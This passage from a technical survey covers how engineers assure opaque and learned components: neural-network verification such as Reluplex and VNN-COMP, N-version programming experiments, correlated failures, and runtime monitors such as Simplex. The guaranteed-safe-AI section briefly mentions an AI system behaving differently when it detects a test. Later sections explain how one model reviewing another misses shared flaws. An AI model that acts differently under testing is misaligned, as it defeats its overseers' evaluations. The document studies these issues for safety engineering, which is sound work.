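| Trains | The crossing transmits the speed limit at the sensor | Each train keeps to the limit until it has passed the road |

A train travelling at 25 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cover the 1,000 metres, so the trains' guarantee satisfies the crossing's assumption. Together the two contracts imply that no train reaches the road while the barriers are up. Each system depends on the other, but the reasoning isn't circular, because the crossing transmits the limit before the train has to obey it.

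Now the train company buys faster trains that read speed limits from a stored map, which gives 40 metres per second for this line. They cover the distance in 25 seconds and reach the road five seconds before the barriers are down. The crossing company has changed nothing, and its proof contains no mistake. The new trains may even pass all of their owner's tests. But nobody guarantees the 40 seconds that the proof assumes, so its conclusion no longer follows.

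Aiello and colleagues warn that the stated assumptions are often incomplete. Suppose the new trains obey the old limit but are so light that the sensor sometimes misses them. When it misses one, the barriers stay up, even though the train meets every condition in the table. The crossing's engineers had assumed that trains would be heavy enough to detect, but they hadn't written that down.

Contracts are still useful for opaque components, because an owner can keep the internals secret and publish only the guarantee. After a change, engineers need to recheck only the guarantees it affects. But somebody has to tell them about the change. Aiello and colleagues restrict their method to systems of systems with a central authority that has power over the constituents. In one without such an authority, a contract may be no more than a description of how a neighbour behaved last year. (The same researchers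 also use contracts to divide up an assurance case.)

### How Reluplex checked a collision-avoidance network

A learned model has no readable design, but it is still a mathematical function, so engineers can prove things about it. An early case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, more than certified aircraft computers could comfortably hold. They tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. The previous check, 1.5 million simulated encounters, couldn't rule out a bad answer between the simulated cases.

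In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks with a method that takes advantage of their simple internal nodes. Each network has 300 of these nodes, and each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

A network with two nodes shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs with two checks. One node outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two. To prove that the result never exceeds 1 for any x between −1 and 1, we can check two cases. If x is zero or positive, the result is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the result is −x, which is also at most 1. Two checks are enough because the output is a linear function of x within each case.

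With 300 nodes, each either on or off, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex postpones splitting nodes into on and off cases and first works out the range of values each node can receive. If x lies between 0.2 and 1, the second node in the small example is always off and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the nodes often settled the rest. Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 nodes.

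Reluplex looks for an input that breaks a property, and if there is none, the property holds. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties. The advisory "clear of conflict" means the aircraft can stay on its course.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
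| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Held on all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
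| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |
| The advice is consistent within a given region (three properties) | 1 each | Held |

The proofs for the first row took about four and a half days of computing.

The two failures led to different decisions. In the "weak left" case, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. They judged the failure on 35 networks acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. They may well be right, in which case the property was wrong. They learned this only because the networks violated the property, and would not have noticed the mistake if the networks had satisfied it.

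Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, and none states that the aircraft will not collide. To prove that a whole encounter ends safely, engineers would also have to model how both aircraft move, how quickly the drone follows the advice and how wrong its sensors can be.

### From 300 nodes to 138 million parameters

Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets.

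The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. The 45 ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, but tools now get just under two minutes for each problem. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

A network's size is a poor guide to how much anyone has proved about it. For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is *local robustness*, which means that the network's answer for one correctly classified photograph stays the same if every pixel changes by up to a small amount. Some problems for the 138-million-parameter network allow only a single pixel to change. In another set, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

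Larger changes are harder to withstand. In one set of problems, researchers had trained networks specifically to be robust and provable, using small photographs. These are the results for two of them:

| Largest change to each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Correct on ordinary photographs | Proved correct under every such change |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The first network lacks a proof for about a third of the photographs. The tool ran out of time on only 6.6 per cent, so most of the missing proofs are due to the network itself. A car maker that needs a detector to miss fewer than one sign in a thousand could not base its argument on proofs like these.

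The tools are software too, and some have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, or reported a violation without a valid example of it. The winner had one such answer, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early prototype had 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and solved 3,108 problems, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. That is a good test record for a program that people largely did not write by hand, but it doesn't prove that the program is right, especially as the organisers often don't know the correct answer and can only compare the tools' answers. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. It would then matter much less who or what wrote the tool.

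#### Rounding errors

The difference between the program on paper and the program in the machine also affects neural networks. Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network does millions of additions, and different processors may do them in different orders.

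A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail for the network that actually runs, because computers round numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, claim that all the leading verification tools they know of have this weakness. Reluplex had a related weakness because it used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee a correct result. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, propose proving properties of the network's code with the rounding included.

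These errors are tiny and matter only when an output is very close to the limit, so an engineer can often allow for them with a margin. For a pedestrian detector, they are a smaller obstacle than the lack of a property to prove.

### Why nobody can write down "recognise every pedestrian"

Engineers can write the condition "the intruder is far away" into an ACAS Xu property as a number of feet, because distance is one of the network's inputs. Other learned models have equally clear requirements. One VNN-COMP set uses networks that predict how to run a power grid, and the properties come from physical limits, such as how much power a line can carry.

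A camera gives a network only the brightness of each pixel. To state in those terms that the network recognises every pedestrian, an engineer would need a formula that is true of all images that show a pedestrian, even one in a raincoat or half hidden by a van, and of no others. That formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, making the network unnecessary. The engineer could instead write the requirement about the street ("if a person is within 40 metres, report a person"), but proving it would require a mathematical model of how every possible street turns into pixels, which nobody has.

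Proofs of local robustness avoid the problem by starting from photographs that people have already labelled. Such a proof covers an enormous number of images that differ very little. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, possible images. All of them look like the original photograph to a person, and none shows the same pedestrian a step further to the left.

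Some researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates images. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator produces the view ahead of a car from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle in front. Engineers can then state a property in terms of distance and prove it for every image the generator can produce from a given range of those numbers. This allows much more natural variation than adjusting pixels. The proof's most important assumption is that the generator can produce everything a real camera might capture, and the only evidence for that comes from testing its images against real photographs.

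Some proofs concern small classifiers that detect, for example, whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model first turns each sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space. The proof then shows that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer everywhere in a box around those points. It doesn't cover the language model that placed the points, or a new paraphrase that falls outside the box.

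### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to much more capable AI. Their proposals, called "guaranteed safe AI", combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system will stay within the specification. Such a guarantee is attractive because it would not depend on having tested the right situations, or on the system behaving the same way when it detects a test.

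Bloomfield and Rushby called these proposals "speculative" in 2025. The tools have improved since, but mainly in the verifier. A better verifier doesn't provide a specification of harm for an assistant that answers questions on any subject, or a model of the people who act on its answers. A world model is hard to build accurately even for a small drone. In one VNN-COMP set, the task is to prove that a learned controller keeps a drone stable, but the drone's motion comes from another small network trained to imitate it. A proof would apply to the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

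The approach is more plausible where engineers already have good equations and clear limits, as they do for power grids and some aircraft functions. There, they may not need to prove anything about the large learned component, because they can prove that a small conventional monitor keeps the component's outputs within the limits.

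## Experiments on redundant versions

In principle, redundancy can make a very reliable system from ordinary parts. If a component fails once in 1,000 demands, and its backup fails equally often but independently, both fail on the same demand only once in a million (0.001 × 0.001). Engineers can support each component's figure with a few thousand tests, whereas testing the one-in-a-million figure directly would take about 4.6 million. The method looks ideal for opaque components because engineers don't need to understand how either one works.

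The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Failures from wear can be nearly independent, for instance in two pumps that differ in age and have separate power supplies, but identical copies share their design faults. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup guidance computer identical to the main one. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that both computers shut down at almost the same time because they received the same number, which was too large for them to handle.

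Identical copies give some protection against software faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely coordinated copies of the same software. The pair survived 82 per cent of the failures caused by software, because many faults cause failures only in a particular internal state and the two copies were seldom in the same state. Engineers need programs with different faults to protect against the remaining failures.

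In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several programs to one specification, and a voter picks the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One supporter suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Supporters also expected testing to be cheaper, since testers could check the versions against each other without working out the right answers.

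### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Earlier experiments had mostly assumed that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to judge from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other.

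Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent of the total. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson could reject independence with 99 per cent confidence if the observed count was 2.33 standard deviations above the expected one, and it was about 100 above.

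Their published counts also show how well pairs and trios of these programs would have performed. The figures below are averages over all possible groups of each size.

| System | Failures per million inputs if independent | Failures per million inputs observed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Two versions, both wrong | 0.36 | 13 |
| Three versions, at least two wrong | 1.1 | 37 |

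Three programs with a voter failed about 19 times less often than a single program, a large improvement for most purposes. But they failed about 34 times more often than an engineer would have predicted by assuming that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, roughly half of which involved two or more programs. In one case, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

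The preliminary analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common background doesn't easily explain them. Professional experience didn't prevent them either. One Irvine participant had programmed professionally for more than ten years, yet the failures of that participant's program coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

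The programs were short, at 1,004 lines or fewer, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson therefore claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem. They advised against using the method in life-critical systems until there was more evidence, but did not call it useless.

### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the work. Knight and Leveson quote the attacks at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis thought that the experiment measured only a "casual programming process" and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

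Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, far lower than any rate the UCLA group had published. They conceded that one of those comparisons might be unfair because its inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. Their stronger point was that nobody had shown that a more careful process prevents *joint* failures. An experiment by Shimeall and Leveson suggested that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that cause joint failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

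The critics also cited different results of their own. In a UCLA study of six flight control programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But this counts faults, whereas a voter compares only outputs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four students made the same mistake about comparing angles, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Other faults, in seemingly unrelated parts of the code, also caused joint failures. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent, and its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that Knight and Leveson considered the programs practically the same.

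The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system fails only when versions agree on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong, even if their answers differed. Which definition is better depends on what happens after the versions disagree. A railway signalling system in Gothenburg ran two programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed, so only a shared wrong answer was dangerous. A flight control system usually has no such safe state to switch to in the air, so it has to keep giving correct commands.

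The best answer to the charge of carelessness came from another experiment, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes the work, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Single programs failed on about 0.6 per cent of inputs and groups of three on 0.02 per cent, a thirtyfold improvement. Michael Lyu, another of the original critics, and his co-authors Cai and Vouk still called the matter "debatable" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005).

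### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs:

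P(both fail) = E(θ²) = (E θ)² + Var θ

Here E θ is the average failure probability of a single version, and (E θ)² is the probability that two versions both fail if their failures are independent. Var θ, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a tenth of those, and that no version fails on the rest:

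E θ = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Independence predicts: 0.001² = 0.000001

Both actually fail: 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

Each version fails once in 1,000 demands, as in the opening example, but both fail together once in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as the once in a million that independence predicts, even though nobody copied anyone's work. When one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a one in ten chance of failing too.

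The same formula fits the 27 student programs. Their average failure rate of 0.0007 gives (E θ)² of about 0.5 in a million, so the variance accounts for almost all of the 13 joint failures per million. (The table has 0.36 instead of 0.5 because it never pairs a program with itself.)

Adding versions usually improves reliability, but slowly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, each version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. An engineer who assumed that the versions failed independently would expect five of them to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but it would take 17.

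Majority voting can correct mistakes that few programmers make, but it can also make failure more likely when most programmers would make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a program by one randomly chosen programmer has a 60 per cent chance of failing on it. A majority vote among three such programs has a 65 per cent chance of failing, and a vote among a very large number fails almost every time.

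Project managers can try to make the versions differ by requiring different algorithms or programming languages. This helps if different inputs are hard for each method. In the example above, if only half of one method's hard inputs were also hard for the other, joint failures would drop to one in 20,000. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* states that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case, even when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods.

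### Using diversity without multiplying

Littlewood and Strigini accept that using different versions is more reliable than using one, but they object to claiming a particular number for the improvement. To measure how often two versions fail together, engineers have to test the pair, and a pair that must fail less than once in a million demands needs as many tests as a single component with the same target. Results from earlier projects don't establish the size of the improvement either, since low dependence between earlier programs doesn't guarantee that new ones will fail together as rarely.

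Diversity may still be worth paying for, because even a good development process occasionally produces a bad program, and a second version limits the harm. Airbus used different software versions in the A320, but Littlewood and colleagues say that certification didn't rely on this. Boeing rejected diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both aircraft used more than one type of processor.

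Downer criticizes more broadly how regulators account for redundancy in their calculations. Nobody can test a component for a billion hours, but if two components each fail once in 10,000 uses, multiplying their failure rates makes them appear to fail together only once in 100 million. The estimated failure rate becomes 10,000 times lower without any extra testing. Downer does not object to installing redundant parts, but argues that the calculation leaves out much of what can go wrong.

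Redundant components may fail together because they share the same surroundings or are maintained by the same people. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks.

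A failing component can also damage the others. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight and a tenth of failures are explosions that destroy the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is:

1 − 0.99² + 0.09² ≈ 2.8 per cent

The first part, 1 − 0.99², is the chance of at least one explosion, and 0.09² is the chance that both engines fail without exploding. With four engines, the total rises to about 3.9 per cent. The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power, but they double the number that might explode.

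A redundant system also needs a part that decides which component to trust. If engineers duplicate that part, they need another to choose between the duplicates, so at some point they have to rely on a single mechanism. It helps if that mechanism can be much simpler than the components it manages.

Downer's criticism applies most strongly where designers multiply failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent. Regulators have been more careful than this with software. Littlewood and colleagues report that the aviation guidance of the time let a company substitute diversity for some other assurance work only if it demonstrated the benefit it claimed.

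### When the versions are learned models

The cost of writing several versions of a program was long a strong argument against N-version programming. Language models now write programs cheaply, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. But three programs from one model may be no more diverse than three attempts by one programmer. If the model usually misreads a sentence in the specification, most of its versions will contain the same mistake, and the voter will select their incorrect output.

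Engineers can also use several learned models as the redundant components, such as two pedestrian detectors in a car. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning still applies if θ(x) is the chance that a model trained for the task gets input x wrong. There are good reasons to expect this chance to vary widely between inputs.

Different models may have learned from the same data. Developers of large language models draw on much of the same public text, so all their models can learn a false statement that is common there. Developers of vision models often start from the same public image collections, with the same wrong labels and missing scenes. Separate companies' private data can also have the same gaps. For example, people in wheelchairs on unlit roads are rare in every company's recordings.

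Similar architectures can also make redundant components more likely to fail on the same inputs. If two detectors shrink each camera image to the same size before processing it, both lose a distant pedestrian who filled only a few pixels. Two language models that split words into similar fragments may both struggle to count letters.

Some developers also train one model on another's output, which is often cheaper than paying people to write examples. The new model can learn the old one's mistakes along with its skills. Two products from different companies may therefore be less independent than they appear, and a buyer may have no way to find out.

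Testers can measure how often two models fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson did for redundant programs. Suppose two detectors each miss 1,000 of 100,000 pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian about ten times. If they share 300 misses, the second detector catches only 70 per cent of the pedestrians that the first one misses, instead of 99 per cent. The labels must not come from a related model, because it may make the same mistakes. For models that answer questions, testers should also record whether the wrong answers match, because comparing answers reveals a mistake only when they differ.

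Better models don't necessarily have more independent errors. Suppose that 5 per cent of inputs are hard, and that models get 80 per cent of those wrong and 5 per cent of the easy ones. Each model's overall error rate is then 8.75 per cent, and when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong 39 per cent of the time. If developers cut the error rate on easy inputs to 0.5 per cent but make no progress on hard ones, the overall error rate falls by about half, to 4.5 per cent, while the chance that a second model is wrong when the first is rises to 72 per cent. The two models are wrong together slightly less often, but the second catches a much smaller share of the first's errors.

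#### One model checking another

The same problem arises when a developer uses one language model to review another's work. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. The reviewing model catches 90 per cent of planted errors in tests, so the developer expects it to miss 50. But if half of the wrong answers come from a flaw that both models share, and the reviewer catches none of those, it misses those 250 plus a tenth of the others, or 275. Testers therefore need to measure the reviewer on the first model's actual mistakes, as identified by people or conventional tools.

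Asking the same model again in slightly different words takes even less work. Researchers tried something similar with Knight and Leveson's programs, changing an input slightly after a failure and running the program again. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. Rephrasing a question can correct an error caused by its wording, but it won't help if the model has learned something false.

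A reviewer is more useful when its task is easier than the original task, or when it has different information. A model that can run a program and inspect the output doesn't have to spot every mistake by reading the code. In a car, radar can detect an obstacle that a camera misses in fog. But one storm can degrade both sensors, so engineers should measure joint failures in the weather where they expect them. They can also pair a learned model with a simple conventional checker that was not trained on the same data.

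## Containing a component with wrappers and runtime monitors

Engineers who take the dependability perspective accept that an opaque component will sometimes fail, and build defences around it to catch dangerous behaviour before it causes harm.

### Defences around bought-in software

Bishop and colleagues recommend choosing these defences while the architecture is still open. For each possible design, engineers work out how each piece of SOUP could fail dangerously and what would limit the harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a factory buys a software package to control the heater on a tank of chemicals. Five of the defences on their list might look like this:

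| Defence | Purpose | On the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | Isolate the package from other software | The package runs on its own processor, so it can't overwrite the alarm system's memory |
| Wrapper | Restrict which features the rest of the system can use | Operators can set only temperatures between 20 and 80 °C |
| Credibility check | Reject implausible results | A reading that jumps from 60 to 400 °C in a second counts as a fault |
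| External interlock | Limit the consequences from outside | A mechanical thermostat cuts the power at 95 °C |
| Watchdog | Detect software that has locked up | A timer cuts the power unless the package resets it every second |

The list also includes diversity, or using two different products, which helps less than it seems to if they fail on the same inputs.

Each defence has gaps. A faulty package can keep resetting the watchdog while it overheats the tank, and the credibility check will accept a steady reading of 60 °C when the tank is really at 90 °C. The thermostat covers both cases because it measures the temperature itself and doesn't depend on the package. But it would not protect against a leaking valve, so engineers still have to know what could go wrong before they can choose a defence.

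### DUST-EXPERT, tool by tool

The developers of DUST-EXPERT, the program that advises on explosive dusts, did this analysis for their development tools as well as for the software the program ran on. They wrote its specification in VDM, a formal specification language, using the IFAD toolbox.

| Tool | Dangerous failure | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| IFAD toolbox | The specification doesn't meet the requirements | Acceptance tests, running the specification as a prototype, proofs of safety properties |
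| IFAD toolbox | It gives the wrong expected answer for a test | The test fails unless the program has a matching fault |
| IFAD toolbox | It misses a mix-up between types of data | Checks in the Prolog code |
| LPA Prolog, for the expert rules | Faulty code | Separate static analysis, acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| Visual C++, for the user interface | Faulty code, or untested code that nobody notices | Separate static analysis, acceptance tests, statistical tests |
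| Visual Test, for automated interface tests | It misses failures | Manual tests on a Windows 3.1 version, tests by the Health and Safety Executive |
| Prolog static checkers | They miss faults | Acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| Prolog coverage tool | It misses untested code | Acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| Microsoft Windows | It fails to display results or read files | The user sees a crash or freeze |

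Most of these defences work before anyone uses the program. A compiler introduces errors during development, so tests of the finished program can reveal them, along with errors from other tools. But many rows depend on the same tests. The test data came partly from the VDM specification, so if the specification contained a wrong formula and the programmers followed it, the program would pass. Finding the mistake would then depend on the acceptance tests and the proofs.

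A few defences work while the program runs. The program shows users the values they typed, which reveals data corrupted in the interface. It also uses *interval arithmetic*, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each calculation. If one quantity is between 10.0 and 10.1 and another is between 9.9 and 10.0, their difference is between 0 and 0.2. A range that wide compared with the answer is a warning that the method is unstable.

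The defence against Windows failures is the weakest, since it covers only those a user would notice. It is acceptable only because nothing dangerous happens when an advisory program stops, whereas a car or aircraft keeps moving after it loses its controller.

### Simplex and the point of no return

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the *Simplex architecture* for systems that can't just stop. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified one (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., *Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). The high-performance controller normally runs the system. A monitor watches the system's state and switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region.

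The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed hasn't crashed, but no controller can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore define a set of *recoverable states*. From every state in the set, the simple controller must have a safe action that keeps the system in the set. If the system starts in the set and the monitor always switches before the system leaves it, the system stays safe whatever the high-performance controller does.

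Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can only brake. The brakes take half a second to act, then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

Switching at 43.3 metres would be slightly too late, because the monitor checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the high-performance controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car may travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 44.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch whenever the gap is below about 46.5 metres.

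This rule works only if the assumption about the brakes is correct. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve half the assumed deceleration, a car that starts braking at 46.5 metres hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second (48 km/h). Engineers could plan for the wet road by setting the switching distance at about 81 metres, but the car would then brake unnecessarily on dry days.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

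The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in place of the high-performance controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't reacted by the last moment when an automatic recovery would still clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and by the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

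Those rescues are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating a failure rate would also require counting the times it should have acted and didn't. Its designers ranked its requirements in the order "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions", because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system finds the ground using a map, without a camera or learned model, but it can't avoid anything missing from the map.

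The standards body ASTM International described a similar arrangement for unmanned aircraft in F3269, first published in 2017, and extended it to aircraft systems generally in a 2021 revision. The standard lets a manufacturer use a complex function that it can't fully assure, as long as a monitor and a recovery function keep the aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds. The manufacturer then needs strong evidence for the monitor and the recovery function. Bloomfield and Rushby cite F3269 as an endorsement of this approach, and say that the assurance case needs a supporting case for these parts and an argument connecting it to the case for the main system.

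### How much a possibly perfect channel adds

Multiplying the failure rates of two channels is unsafe, because an input that is hard for one may be hard for the other. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a product that engineers can use. For the simple channel, they replaced the probability of failure with the probability that the channel is *imperfect*, meaning that it contains some fault that could make it fail dangerously. If p_A is the chance that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B is the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, then:

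P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the simple channel is perfect, the pair cannot fail dangerously. If it is imperfect, the bound covers the worst case, in which it fails every time the complex channel does. The probabilities can be multiplied because a program is either perfect or not before any demand arrives, so a demand that makes the complex channel fail does not affect whether the simple one is perfect.

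If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 95 per cent confident that the simple channel is perfect, the pair fails at most once in 20,000 demands (0.001 × 0.05). To claim at most one failure in a million demands, the engineers would need to be 99.9 per cent confident that the simple channel is perfect.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter that summarises the result, lists the conditions the result depends on. The system must have a safe state to go to, be safe as long as either channel works, and have a perfect way to tell when the complex channel has failed. The bound also leaves out any harm from unnecessary interventions.

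Engineers don't know the true values of p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If they have misunderstood a requirement, for example, the complex channel may fail and the simple one may be imperfect for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the chance of a common cause that defeats both:

P(both fail) = C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the engineers' average estimates. The chapter sets C at 10⁻⁵, the lowest figure that Britain's nuclear industry lets anyone claim for common-cause faults, and each estimate at 10⁻³, for a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Common-cause faults account for nine-tenths of that total, so making the complex channel ten times more reliable would lower it only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. The example is only illustrative, because the industry's figure is per operating hour and the formula is per demand.

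A learned model can serve as the complex channel, because engineers need only an estimate of how often that channel fails in use, but it is a poor candidate for the simple channel, which has to be probably perfect.

### Can the monitor measure the danger itself?

Containment works for a learned model much as it does for SOUP if engineers can measure the unsafe state without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. They also suggest changing the product to make such a monitor possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic.

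On a public road, the monitor has to locate other people. It could use radar and emergency braking without any machine learning, but this would address only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million American crashes into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

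A monitor with learned perception could recognise more dangers, and earlier, but engineers can't assure it in the same way. Some proposed monitors check a car's planned movements against the main system's picture of the road. If the main system misses a pedestrian, the monitor will miss them too and approve a path that hits them.

Bloomfield and Rushby use both kinds in their nested defences, which they compare to those of a nuclear power station, where a limitation system is meant to keep the plant within safe limits before the shutdown system has to act. In a car, the main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while a simple emergency guard would detect an unknown obstacle and brake hard. A learned safety system between the two could have changed lanes earlier, "just in case", making harsh braking rarer.

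Engineers can also use several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions called a *micro operational design domain*. In dense traffic, a guard might combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a fast road, another might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and slow the car. Because each guard has less to handle, it should raise fewer false alarms and intervene more gently. But another component has to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be simple enough to do without machine learning, though they offer it as a research proposal, not a tested design.

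### Letting the monitor use a learned output

*Synergistic Simplex* builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which the monitor looks for obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its detection algorithm uses no learning, and researchers have derived conditions under which it is guaranteed to find an obstacle. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if:

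y ≥ kx + b

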